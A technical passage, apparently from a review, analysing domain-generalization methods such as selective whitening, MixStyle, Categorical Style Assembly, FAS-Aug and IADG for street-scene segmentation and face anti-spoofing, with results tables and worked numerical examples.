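| Full whitening | 33.21 | 32.67 | 37.35 | 34.41 | 27.57 | 72.06 |
| Whitening with a margin | 33.57 | 33.18 | 38.42 | 35.06 | 27.29 | 71.96 |
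| Selective whitening | 36.58 | 35.20 | 40.33 | 37.37 | 28.30 | 72.10 |

Selective whitening beat the baseline by almost ten points on real photos, but instance normalization alone accounts for about seven of them. Full whitening was no better than normalization alone, which fits the concern that it also removes useful correlations.

The method lost 1.35 points on new images from GTAV itself, compared with 0.55 for normalization alone. When Peng, Lei and colleagues (2022) re-implemented it in *Semantic-Aware Domain Generalized Segmentation*, it also lost between 1.2 and 1.9 points on the source domain for each of five training sets.

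The benefit was smaller when the training images were real. With Cityscapes as the source, selective whitening averaged 45.1% over four unseen datasets, compared with 44.9% for the margin version and 44.2% for normalization alone. Nearly all of its lead over normalization came from BDD-100K and Mapillary. On the two synthetic sets, the results were within 0.1 points of each other.

The number of clusters also matters. With more clusters, the exempt group shrinks and the loss suppresses more pairs. The average on real photos fell from 37.4% with three clusters to 35.9% with five and 35.2% with twenty, close to the 34.4% for full whitening. This is good evidence that suppressing too many pairs does harm. But Choi and colleagues judged three clusters best using scores that included the unseen datasets. On GTAV, five clusters did slightly better than three (72.3% against 72.1%), so a developer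 without any target images might have chosen five and gained 1.3 points over normalization instead of 2.7.

### Repeat tests and stronger baselines

Other researchers have re-implemented both methods. The next table gives the average mIoU on the same three sets of real photos after training on GTAV. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2022) ran their tests for *WildNet*, and *PASTA* (2022) takes its figures from earlier publications. VGG-16 is an older network, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50.

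| Figures from | Network | Normalization only | Selective whitening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 34.63 | 37.37 | +2.74 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 36.48 | 38.27 | +1.79 |
| Lee and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 37.02 | 38.00 | +0.98 |
| Lee and colleagues | VGG-16 | 30.74 | 31.10 | +0.37 |
| Peng and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 37.99 | 40.15 | +2.16 |
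| Peng and colleagues | VGG-16 | 32.07 | 34.22 | +2.15 |
| *PASTA* | ResNet-101 | 36.13 | 35.38 | −0.75 |

Selective whitening did better in six of the seven comparisons, so it probably does help in this setting, by one or two points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the three averages for selective whitening on ResNet-101 differ by almost five points, although the method, training data and test sets are nominally the same. This difference is larger than the largest gain in the table, so we can learn little from comparing a new method with a published figure for selective whitening unless the same team has run both.

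Data augmentation poses a more serious challenge. *PASTA* randomly changes the strength of the different frequencies in each training image, altering the highest ones the most. A plain ResNet-50 trained this way reached 43.8% on the real photos. With the same augmentation, instance normalization reached 43.1% and selective whitening 42.9%. On ResNet-101, the three figures were 45.4%, 44.5% and 45.0%, in the same order. *PASTA* describes the augmentation as complementary to selective whitening, since adding it improved the whitened ResNet-50 by 5.5 points. But adding whitening to a network that already had the augmentation brought no benefit.

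Simpler augmentations can also produce large gains. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the GTAV images. This alone raised the average for a ResNet-50 from 31.5% to 37.9%, but for a transformer only from 35.1% to 36.5%.

Schwonberg, El Bouazati and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, found no benefit from colour jitter when they trained on SYNTHIA and tested on Cityscapes. Random cropping alone gave 35.4%, and adding jitter lowered this to 34.2%. Their best combination, which randomly cropped, resized and warped the images, reached 37.8%. They list RobustNet at 37.2%, though their own network had a different segmentation head.

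Choi and colleagues already used colour jitter and blur as augmentation for all their models, so selective whitening gave a gain beyond what those provided. *PASTA* suggests that this gain may disappear when the augmentation is stronger. If so, selective whitening is most useful when developers can't produce enough variety in the training images.

### Does the mask select the right pairs?

Selective whitening beat full whitening by three points in the original tests. The mask may select the right pairs, or it may help only because it suppresses fewer of them. An experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that suppressing fewer pairs explains at least part of the gain. They divided the channels into groups of neighbours and removed correlations only within each group. Channel order has no particular meaning, so this choice of pairs was essentially arbitrary, yet the average on real photos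 rose to 35.2%, compared with 31.7% for full whitening.

The clean test would be to compare the selective mask with a random mask of as many pairs, but *RobustNet* doesn't include this comparison. In the first of two visual checks, Choi and colleagues sorted photos by their most sensitive covariance and by their least sensitive one. The photos became darker as the sensitive covariance fell, and the scenes became simpler as the insensitive one fell. This supports their interpretation, but only for two pairs out of thousands.

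Second, they trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the baseline's features and then gave it features from the whitened network. The reconstructions kept the shapes but lost much of the colour and lighting. However, the decoder had never been trained on the whitened features, so the colour may still have been there in a form it couldn't use.

### Shifts that the alterations do not imitate

The mask measures sensitivity to colour jitter and blur, so it helps with a new camera only to the extent that the camera changes the same correlations. Suppose a pair of features has a correlation of 0.7 in both the original and the altered copy, but 0.1 when a phone compresses the image heavily. Its measured variance is zero, so the loss does not suppress it, and the classifier may rely on it. Sensor noise, reflections and light from one side could cause the same problem.

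Unless they push pixels to pure black or white, the jitter's changes to brightness and contrast don't affect the correlations after the first layer, even though the jitter can multiply brightness by anything from 0.2 to 1.8. The first layer only computes weighted sums of pixels, so a uniform change in brightness or contrast rescales and shifts each channel, and instance normalization cancels this. Only the changes in hue, saturation and blur can still affect the correlations at that point.

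*Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) tested augmentations on several clinical datasets and found that basic colour jitter was not varied enough to bridge severe shifts, such as differences in how laboratories stain tissue. The paper tested jitter as augmentation, but a mask built from the same jitter would probably miss these differences too.

Choi and colleagues expected that other alterations could improve the method. A developer of a face system could add compression, noise and low resolution to the copies, and the mask would then include pairs sensitive to those changes too. But a larger mask suppresses more pairs, and the results for different numbers of clusters show that this can lower accuracy.

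K-means clustering always divides the pairs into three groups, so the loss suppresses the upper two even if no correlation changes much.

### Pairs that carry the label

A pair can also be sensitive to the alterations and still be useful, and the criterion cannot detect this because it never uses the labels. Choi and colleagues report that colour changes and blur did not harm the content of street scenes, but in face anti-spoofing the same changes can make a real face look like a printed one.

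Suppose two channels respond to fine skin texture and have a correlation of 0.7 for live faces. Printing and re-photographing a face blurs the texture, so their correlation for prints is 0.1. When the algorithm blurs a live face to make the altered copy, the correlation drops to 0.2. The variance of 0.7 and 0.2 is 0.0625, which is between those of pairs A and B in the earlier example, so the mask would include this pair. The loss then pushes the correlation towards zero for both live faces and prints, and the difference of 0.6 between them shrinks or disappears.

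Lee and colleagues object more generally that style and content are not independent, so whitening the style may also remove content that the network needs. They instead added varied styles and content from a large collection of ordinary photos. With ResNet-50, this gave 43.0% on the three real datasets, compared with 38.3% for selective whitening in the same tests. Because their method used extra real photos, the difference is weak evidence about why whitening did worse.

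Recent papers still raise this objection. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes the limited gains from whitening to the difficulty of separating the two kinds of feature, and *Multiple Domain Generalization Using Category Information Independent of Domain Differences* (2026) repeats the argument from *WildNet*. Both make the point while reviewing earlier work and add little evidence for it.

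Peng and colleagues object that whitening ignores the classes, so it can push together features of different objects that were well separated before. Their version uses the classifier's weights to find which channels matter for which class. It then removes correlations only between channels of different classes, which should do less damage. This raised the average to 37.5%, from 35.2% with arbitrary groups. The approach does not transfer easily to face anti-spoofing, which has only two classes and where a single feature may matter for both.

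Other methods also compare an image with an altered copy but use the comparison differently. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of more than 40 methods, describes several variants. DIRL measures the sensitivity of each channel and decorrelates the most sensitive 30%. BlindNet includes a loss that makes the covariance matrices of the original and the copy similar, without requiring the covariances to be zero. For pair A, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, this loss would be satisfied if both became 0.5. The pair could then still carry information about the label, as long as the alteration no longer changed its correlation.

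The survey lists averages of 40.6% for DIRL and 44.7% for BlindNet with ResNet-50, both above the 37.4% that Choi and colleagues reported. Both methods have other components, so the whitening step may not be the reason for their higher averages. *RobustSurg* (2025), a method for labelling surgical scenes, keeps the selective loss but applies it after an extra block that refines the normalized features.

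For faces, Zhou and colleagues also warn that whitening everything would remove features that separate live faces from spoofs. They replace the clusters with a fixed share of the most sensitive pairs, using a larger share for live faces than for spoofs. This limits how many pairs the loss can suppress, but the method still selects them by their sensitivity to a change of style.

The damage may be smaller than the print example suggests, because the whitening loss competes with the loss on the labels. If a correlation helps enough in predicting the labels, the network can keep some of it despite the penalty. The network can also rely on the pattern within a single channel, as it can after instance normalization.

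## Creating training features with new styles

Selective whitening compares each image with an altered copy, which Choi and colleagues made with colour jitter and blur. Zhou and colleagues instead alter the features inside the network, using statistics from other training images. The classifier also trains on the altered features, so it learns from each face in more than one style.

### Replacing an image's statistics

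The basic operation is again AdaIN, with $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ as the new mean and standard deviation of each channel. Here is an example with two channels and four positions.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Mean and deviation | 5 and 2.24 | 2.5 and 1.12 |
| Values after stripping | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| New mean and deviation | 10 and 1.12 | 6 and 2.24 |
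| Restyled values | 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5 | 3, 7, 5, 9 |

High and low values stay where they were, so the layout of the face is preserved. The correlation between the two channels also stays at 0.8. But if the next layer adds the channels together, the correlation between the sum and channel 2 is 0.91 for the original values and 0.98 for the restyled ones. A whitening mask can therefore detect the new style only after at least one more layer.

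Huang and Belongie explain AdaIN using the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of these strokes produces a high mean in that channel, and AdaIN gives a photo's features the same high mean. The same would happen in a channel that detects screen ripples, so if AdaIN gives a live face the feature statistics of a replay, the later layers might respond as they would to a replay.

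### MixStyle

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, a different team from the one behind the face method, blend the statistics of two training images. The new values for image $x$ and a randomly chosen partner $\tilde x$ are

$$\sigma^* = \lambda\,\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde x), \qquad \mu^* = \lambda\,\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, so it is usually close to 0 or 1. In about four out of five draws, one of the two images supplies more than 90% of the blend, so MixStyle usually either leaves the style almost unchanged or swaps it almost completely. It runs on a random half of the training steps and is off when the network is in use.

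They tested the method on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of the four types and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% when each picture's partner was chosen at random, and to 83.7% when the partner always came from a different type of picture.

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of partner. Using MixStyle after the first three of the network's four blocks gave the 82.8% accuracy. Using it after the fourth as well lowered accuracy to 75.6%, worse than with no mixing. In the MixStyle paper's plots, the statistics of the last block grouped images by object instead of by type of picture, so mixing them probably blurred the classes. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for faces. Exchanging styles in early layers worked worst, possibly because the class of a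 spoof depends on fine texture, which early layers capture.

### Categorical Style Assembly

Zhou and colleagues object that random mixing mostly reproduces whichever styles are most common in the training data, and that mixing a live face with a spoof may make its label wrong. Their method, Categorical Style Assembly (CSA), addresses both problems:

1. In every epoch, it takes the channel means and deviations of the training images, with live faces and spoofs kept apart.
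2. For each class, farthest point sampling picks 64 dissimilar styles. This procedure starts from one style and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen.
3. For each image, the method draws 64 random weights $w_l$ and blends the stored styles of the same class:

$$\mu^* = \sum_{l=1}^{64} w_l\,\mu_l, \qquad \sigma^* = \sum_{l=1}^{64} w_l\,\sigma_l$$

4. AdaIN applies the blend to the image's features. The original and restyled features both go to the classifier, with the same label.

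As an example of step 2, suppose six images have channel means of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 9. A random draw returns a 2 half the time. Farthest point sampling from a 2 picks the 9 next, so the first two samples include the rare style. However, a style can also be rare because the face detector cropped the image badly, and the procedure does not distinguish such styles from other rare ones.

Giving live faces only live styles also has a drawback. If most live faces in the training data are sharp and most spoofs are blurred, most of the restyled live faces will be sharp too, and the network can keep using sharpness as a shortcut. Exchanging styles between the classes would weaken the link between sharpness and live faces, but it would also transfer the texture of paper and screens. Farthest point sampling should help a little, because it picks out the few blurred live faces and uses them more often.

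### Does the method create styles outside the source data?

Zhou and colleagues say that CSA generates some styles from outside the source distribution, especially for spoofs, but the formula limits this. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are never negative and add up to one. Each blended mean is therefore a weighted average of stored means and lies between the lowest and highest of them. The same is true of the standard deviations.

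Blending can still produce styles between the stored ones. If one stored style has channel means of 2 and 8 and another has 8 and 2, an even blend has means of 5 and 5, which perhaps no training image has. But no blend of the two can reach 8 and 8, or 10 and 5. If a new phone's colour cast is strong enough to push a channel's mean above the highest stored value, CSA cannot reproduce it.

The limit applies to the statistics, not to individual feature values. One face may have a bright highlight far above its channel's mean, and combining it with another face's large standard deviation can give a value higher than any in the training data. So the restyled features may be new even though their means and standard deviations stay within the training range.

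Most blends also use few styles. All 64 parameters of the Dirichlet distribution are 1/64, and for such a distribution the expected sum of squared weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l w_l^2\Big] = \frac{1+\tfrac{1}{64}}{1+64\cdot\tfrac{1}{64}} \approx 0.51$$

This sum would be 1 for a single style, 0.5 for an even blend of two and 0.016 for an even blend of all 64. A typical blend is therefore about as concentrated as an even mix of two styles, though one style usually dominates, with a little over 60% of the weight on average. MixStyle scores 0.92 on the same measure, close to a single style.

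The evidence that CSA creates styles from outside the source data is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions. In the plot, the chosen styles are spread over nearly all the source samples. Some of CSA's features lie apart from those samples, while the features from SSAN's shuffling stay among them. t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the plot is reasonable evidence that CSA's output is more varied than SSAN's. It can't show that a point lies outside the range of the source data, because a blend halfway between two clusters can also end up in an empty part of the plot. Greater variety also doesn't show that the new styles resemble those of an unseen camera. A better test would measure, in the original feature space, whether images from the unseen dataset are closer to the blends than to the nearest training image.

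### What the comparison on O shows

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of restyling, with C, I and M as sources and O as the unseen dataset. *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the style hallucination module (SHM) for street scenes. SHM already used farthest point sampling and Dirichlet weights, but it ignores classes.

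| Restyling method | HTER (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MixStyle | 15.00 | 92.72 |
| SSAN's shuffled assembly | 13.29 | 93.38 |
| SHM | 11.18 | 94.34 |
| Categorical Style Assembly | 8.86 | 97.14 |

CSA differs from SHM mainly by adding the class rule, and its HTER was 2.3 points lower. A single difference like this could be chance, but two other teams, Yang and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues, also got better results when they exchanged styles only between faces with the same label.

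Farthest point sampling has less support. SHM beat MixStyle by 3.8 points here, but the two also differ in how many styles they blend. On street scenes, Zhao and colleagues tested it more directly by changing only the source of the styles. The average mIoU on real photos was 37.9% with random numbers as styles, 39.2% with the centres of k-means clusters, 41.1% with MixStyle and 42.4% with farthest point sampling. Cluster centres are typical styles, so their poor result suggests that rare styles help, but farthest point sampling beat MixStyle by only 1.3 points. Choosing the styles only once, at the start of training, lowered the average to below 41%, which supports refreshing them.

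All four rows of the face table come from the full framework, which includes the whitening loss. A better restyling method may therefore help by giving the classifier more varied examples, by improving the whitening mask, or both. In a separate test without the whitening loss, adding CSA lowered the HTER from 16.94% to 12.50%, so CSA seems to help even when used only as augmentation.

### Imitating cameras, printers and screens

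Another approach is to alter the image itself by imitating effects with known physical causes. This can produce effects absent from the training images, but only ones the designers thought of. *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (Cai, Soh et al., 2024) introduces FAS-Aug, a set of eight such operations. Three imitate camera effects and keep the image's label. The other five imitate the effects of a print or a screen, so the result counts as a spoof even if the original was a live face.

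| Operation | What it imitates | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Converting between RGB colour profiles | Another camera's colours | Unchanged |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | A low-resolution camera | Unchanged |
| Motion blur | Hand tremor | Unchanged |
| Overlaying a faint background picture | Reflection in a screen | Spoof |
| Overlaying a ripple texture | Moiré patterns | Spoof |
| Overlaying printing dots (two versions) | Halftone printing | Spoof |
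| Converting through a printer's colour profile | Colour distortion in print | Spoof |

The overlays use a weighted average of the face $I$ and a texture $B$:

$$\hat I = (1-\gamma)\,I + \gamma B$$

For moiré patterns, $\gamma$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.3. At 0.3, a pixel value of 200 blended with a texture value of 100 becomes 170, a clear change. At 0.01, no pixel on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by more than 2.55. A live face with such a faint overlay still gets the label "spoof", so the weakest examples may act as labelling errors.

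Cai and colleagues compared FAS-Aug with ordinary augmentation, such as rotation and contrast changes. The table gives the HTER in per cent. ViT-Convpass is a vision transformer with added convolutional layers.

| Network and augmentation | Unseen M | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 16.12 | 18.00 | 22.84 | 21.43 | 19.60 |
| ResNet-18, FAS-Aug | 10.34 | 21.50 | 21.94 | 15.13 | 17.23 |
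| ResNet-18, FAS-Aug and two extra losses | 8.04 | 19.50 | 20.67 | 12.10 | 15.08 |
| ViT-Convpass, ordinary | 13.33 | 7.61 | 14.44 | 10.74 | 11.53 |
| ViT-Convpass, FAS-Aug | 5.29 | 7.89 | 14.22 | 8.31 | 8.93 |
| ViT-Convpass, FAS-Aug and two extra losses | 4.62 | 7.28 | 10.89 | 6.77 | 7.39 |

FAS-Aug lowered the average by more than two points for both networks, but it made both worse on C. Cai and colleagues suspect that the networks came to rely on the artificial traces. A network that relies on moiré ripples to detect spoofs will accept a print, which has none. One of their extra losses therefore penalizes differences in the average loss on spoofs between the source datasets and their augmented versions. This loss is similar to VREx, which did badly in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, but it applies only to spoofs. On O, adding this loss alone to ViT-Convpass with FAS-Aug lowered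 the HTER slightly, from 8.31% to 7.81%.

FAS-Aug also improved three existing detectors on O when Cai and colleagues retrained them from their published code. HTER fell from 16.92% to 13.79% for SSAN, from 16.73% to 15.25% for SSDG, and from 8.69% to 7.41% for FLIP, which uses a pretrained image-and-text model. This is better evidence than a comparison between published scores, since only the augmentation changed. Cai and colleagues also trained ViT-Convpass without real spoofs, using live faces and artificial spoofs made with one operation at a time. Its AUC on O was well above chance and roughly as good as that of MADDG, which was trained on real spoofs, so the artificial traces must have something in common with real ones.

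These augmentations are less useful for masks because they vary the camera and add print marks but don't reproduce the look of materials such as silicone. When Cai and colleagues trained on one mask dataset and tested on another, FAS-Aug lowered the HTER only from 43.7% to 42.6%, still close to guessing.

### Where the camera ends and the attack begins

The table of operations separates changes that a camera can cause from changes that reveal a spoof, but researchers classify some changes differently. *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) applies colour jitter to live faces and labels the results as print attacks, and *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) reuses the technique. Choi and colleagues treat colour jitter as a harmless style change, so the same altered face can be labelled live in one system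 and a spoof in another.

A network that learns to ignore colour changes may miss a print with distorted colours, while one that treats them as evidence of a spoof may reject live users under an unusual lamp. The right choice depends on how often each situation occurs where the detector will be used, which cannot be determined from the training images.

Pasting patches from one face image into another makes training harder without requiring a judgement about colours. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) combines FAS-Aug with an augmentation that pastes pieces of a live face into a spoof image and keeps the label "spoof". *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) adds both augmentations and a loss on individual patches to DINOv2, a large pretrained network. The average AUC over the four standard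 tests rose from 96.25% to 97.66%. It rose by about 2.9 points on I and 2.7 on O, but fell by half a point on M. Because all three were added together, the gain from FAS-Aug alone is unknown.

### Generating spoofs with a trained model

A generative model can learn what spoofs look like from examples, so nobody has to program each effect. *DiffFAS* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in small steps. The model trains on pairs of pictures of the same person, one live and one spoof. It learns to rebuild the spoof from a noisy version, using a second spoof of the same type as a guide to the texture. To make a new spoof, the system adds some noise to a live face and then removes it, guided by a spoof that can come from another dataset.

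The guide's style again consists of means and variances, but the model computes them for patches as well as for the whole image. It uses larger patches for the means than for the variances, because means over small patches preserve too much of the guide's face.

With M unseen, adding the generated spoofs lowered the HTER of a ResNet-18 from 9.67% to 7.71%. M is so small that classifying about three more live videos correctly would lower the HTER by the same amount. Ge and colleagues trained another network on only M and I, with and without a loss that makes it learn more from high-quality images.

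| Training method | Unseen C, HTER (%) | Unseen O, HTER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 24.57 | 24.16 |
| Generated spoofs only | 16.91 | 18.02 |
| Quality loss only | 15.50 | 16.99 |
| Both | 15.06 | 16.19 |

Generated spoofs helped a great deal on their own, but combining them with the quality loss, which takes far less compute, improved results by less than a point over the quality loss alone. They helped more with unusual attacks. In two cross-dataset tests that include masks, they lowered the HTER of the quality loss from 8.67% to 7.09% and from 15.15% to 12.67%. This is consistent with the idea that generation matters most where real examples are scarce.

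The method has limits similar to those of CSA. It uses only attack styles from the source datasets, so it can put a known kind of print on a new face but cannot produce a new kind of attack. Ge and colleagues also say that it cannot yet make a spoof of a person who has no real spoof in the training set.

Generated images may also create a new shortcut. The diffusion model adds only spoofs to the training data, so any trace it leaves in an image predicts the spoof label perfectly. Passing some live faces through the model without a spoof guide, and keeping them labeled as live, would remove that link.

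Some newer methods generate features instead of images. *Self-supervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* (2025) describes a detector that trains without any real spoofs. A small network produces artificial spoof features, and a memory of earlier ones steers it towards uncovered parts of the feature space. This is similar to farthest point sampling, but a trained network can go beyond the range of stored examples. However, it may produce features that no real attack would cause.

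Generators also depend on real images. *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) reports an experiment on the related task of detecting printed eyes and cosmetic contact lenses. The first generator was trained on real images, and adding its output to the real data improved the detectors. Each later generator was trained only on the output of the one before. The FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 20.4 in the second generation to 49.3 in the fourth. Synthetic images from the early generations were the most useful as training data.

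## Combining asymmetric whitening, style diversification and per-image filters

Zhou and colleagues combine style diversification with selective whitening in a framework called Instance-Aware Domain Generalization (IADG). Categorical Style Assembly (CSA) makes restyled copies of the features. Asymmetric Instance Adaptive Whitening (AIAW) then suppresses the correlations that change most between original and copy, with more of them suppressed for live faces than for spoofs. A third component, the Dynamic Kernel Generator, computes some of the network's filters separately for each image. IADG needs a live-or-spoof label for every training image, but no label for the dataset the image came from.

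To see how the components fit together, suppose that one of the training images is a live face from dataset C.

### A filter computed from the image

The face first passes through the feature extractor. This is the same convolutional network that ANRL uses, except that the Dynamic Kernel Generator replaces the second convolutional block of each stage.

An ordinary block applies the same filters to every image. Zhou and colleagues argue that a single fixed filter cannot suit all the variety in several datasets. Their block splits the incoming channels into two halves, $X^a$ and $X^b$, and treats them differently:

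1. It averages each channel of $X^a$ over all positions. A small convolutional block $g$ turns these averages into the weights of a filter $W$, which the network then applies to $X^a$.
2. It applies a fixed filter, $W_0$, to $X^b$.
3. It joins the two results, and another convolutional block $h$ mixes them.

With $*$ for convolution, the output is

$$F = h\big(\big[\,W * X^a,\; W_0 * X^b\,\big]\big), \qquad W = g\big(\text{mean}(X^a)\big)$$

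In a layer with 128 channels, 64 would pass through the computed filter and 64 through the fixed one. Training adjusts $g$, $W_0$ and $h$ together, so the network learns a rule for making filters.

Suppose a channel has an average of 50 in a dim photo and 100 in a bright one, and the ripples from a screen have heights of 5 and 10. If the rule sets the filter's weight to 100 divided by the average, the weights are 2 and 1, and the ripples have a height of 10 in both outputs. Instance normalization could also correct this difference, but a computed filter can change the pattern it responds to as well. For instance, it could smooth over neighbouring positions when a noise-sensitive channel has a high average.

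The filter depends on the image only through the channel averages, so two photos with the same averages get the same filter, however different their textures are. Channel averages are part of what this literature calls style. The generator therefore makes the processing depend on style, while the whitening loss is meant to make the features less dependent on it. The two aims are compatible if the network uses the averages to correct for the camera. However, no term in the loss requires this, and the network could instead use the averages to recognise a source dataset. If a new camera produces averages outside the training range, the generator has to extrapolate.

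### Ranking the channel pairs

CSA now makes a second version of the face's features, using a blend of styles from other live faces. Both versions continue through the network. After instance normalization, the training procedure computes the correlations between channels for each version.

Zhou and colleagues measure each pair's sensitivity as in *RobustNet*, but they rank the pairs instead of clustering them, which they say is faster. They select the top 0.3% for live faces and the top 0.06% for spoofs. A layer with 128 channels has $128 \times 127 / 2 = 8{,}128$ pairs, so the loss suppresses about 24 of them in live faces and about 5 in spoofs.

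If $M_c$ is the mask for class $c$ and $\Sigma_t$ contains the correlations of version $t$ of an image in that class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AIAW}} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\{\text{live, spoof}\}}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\{\text{original, restyled}\}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\Sigma_t \odot M_c\|\,\big]$$

The formulas use one ranking for both classes, so the 5 pairs for spoofs are the top 5 of the 24 pairs for live faces. The example below shows what three invented pairs would add to the loss for one image, before averaging. The ranks come from averages over many images.

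| Rank of pair | Correlation in original | Correlation in restyled version | Added if live | Added if spoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The loss includes both versions because a correlation that is zero in the original could reappear when the style changes. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier whitening losses constrained only the original.

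They also say the loss "highlights" the insensitive correlations, but the formula has no term for them. The pair ranked 2,000th adds nothing to the loss whether its correlation is 0.6 or 0, so the loss neither strengthens nor preserves that correlation. It depends instead on the other losses, which train the network to recognise spoofs and predict depth.

In the paper's pictures of the correlation matrices, AIAW leaves most entries near zero and only a few large. This is surprising because the mask covers at most 0.3% of the pairs. One explanation may be that the ranking is updated during training. Once a pair's correlation has fallen to zero in both versions, it no longer changes with style, so it would drop down the ranking and another pair would take its place. The mask would then limit how many pairs the loss suppresses at once, but many more than 24 could be suppressed by the end of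 training. Channel pairs also share filters, so weakening one correlation can weaken others.

Restyling within each class partly addresses the concern that a mask based on blur may include the correlations that separate skin from paper. CSA gives live faces only styles from live faces, so those correlations should change less between the two versions. They can still change, because a blurred live face in the training data can supply much the same style.

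### Why live faces get the larger share

As in SSDG, the loss is asymmetric because spoofs vary more than live faces. Zhou and colleagues want the features of live faces to be compact and those of spoofs to remain more spread out. If a correlation is close to zero in every live face, they are all alike in that respect. A print and a replay can still differ in the 19 or so pairs that the loss suppresses only for live faces.

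The unequal masks may also let the network reduce the loss by making those 19 correlations weak in live faces while leaving them strong in spoofs, an effect that Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. A strong correlation would then indicate a spoof, so the whitening loss would help to separate the classes as well as remove style. This could be useful if the correlations reflect print grain. But the mask includes them because they are among the most sensitive to style, so a new phone that strengthens them could cause the detector to reject live users. Comparing these correlations in live faces and spoofs from an unseen dataset would show whether this happens.

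### The remaining losses and inference

The classifier receives both versions of the face with the label "live", and its loss is the sum of the two negative log-probabilities. If it gives the original a 90% chance of being live and the restyled version 60%, the loss is $0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62$. Most of the loss comes from the restyled version, so the training update mainly improves the network's response to the unfamiliar style.

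A separate part of the network, the depth estimator, predicts a depth map from each version. With $D$ for the estimator and $Y_{\text{dep}}$ for the target map, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{Dep}} = \|D(F_{\text{org}})-Y_{\text{dep}}\|_2^2+\|D(F_{\text{aug}})-Y_{\text{dep}}\|_2^2$$

For a live face, the target is an estimate from PRNet, a network that reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of a face from one photo. Both versions share the same target, which trains the network to find the same relief regardless of style.

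IADG's published experiments do not include a version without the depth loss. The later method in *Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) uses the same type of convolutional network, and adding a depth loss to that method lowered its HTER by 2.1 to 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. Some of IADG's accuracy therefore probably comes from depth supervision, which many competing methods also use.

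The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{Cls}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{Dep}} + L_{\text{AIAW}}$$

The whitening loss has no adjustable weight, so its influence depends on what $\mathbb{E}$ averages over. If 24 pairs have correlations of 0.5, they add 12 when the loss sums over pairs and averages only over images, but about 0.0015 when it also averages over all 8,128 pairs. The paper calls $\mathbb{E}$ an arithmetic mean without saying whether it includes the pairs, so anyone rebuilding the method needs to check the code. Backpropagation from the total loss adjusts all the weights, including those of the filter generator.

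At inference, a new face passes through the network once. The system makes no restyled version and computes no mask or whitening loss. It could not use these as it does in training, because both CSA and the choice of mask depend on the label, which is now unknown. Of the three components, only the Dynamic Kernel Generator adds computation at this stage, because it still generates new filters for each face.

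### Results on the four datasets

The table compares IADG with AMEL, which had the lowest average HTER of the earlier methods Zhou and colleagues list. All figures are percentages.

| Unseen dataset | IADG, HTER | IADG, AUC | AMEL, HTER | AMEL, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 8.86 | 97.14 | 11.31 | 93.96 |
| I | 10.62 | 94.50 | 18.60 | 88.79 |
| M | 5.41 | 98.19 | 10.23 | 96.62 |
| C | 8.70 | 96.44 | 11.88 | 94.39 |
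| Average | 8.40 | 96.57 | 13.01 | 93.44 |

An average lead of 4.6 points is large for this test, but its size depends on which versions of the earlier methods are included. For SSDG and SSAN, Zhou and colleagues list results from older networks that are closer to their own. *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) also lists the ResNet-18 versions. SSAN with ResNet-18 averaged 9.8%, 1.4 points behind IADG, and did better than IADG on I. Newer systems have overtaken all of these, and the best version of *DIME* averages 5.43% on the same four tests.

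IADG's advantage also shrinks when there are fewer training datasets. When Zhou and colleagues trained it only on M and I, its HTER was 24.07% on C and 18.47% on O, compared with 24.52% and 19.68% for AMEL. The margin is only about half a point on C and 1.2 points on O, though they describe it as large. The AUC was about three points higher on both, which suggests that IADG ranked the faces better than the HTER implies. If CSA is important to the method, the benefit should be smaller here, because M and I together give it styles from only three cameras.

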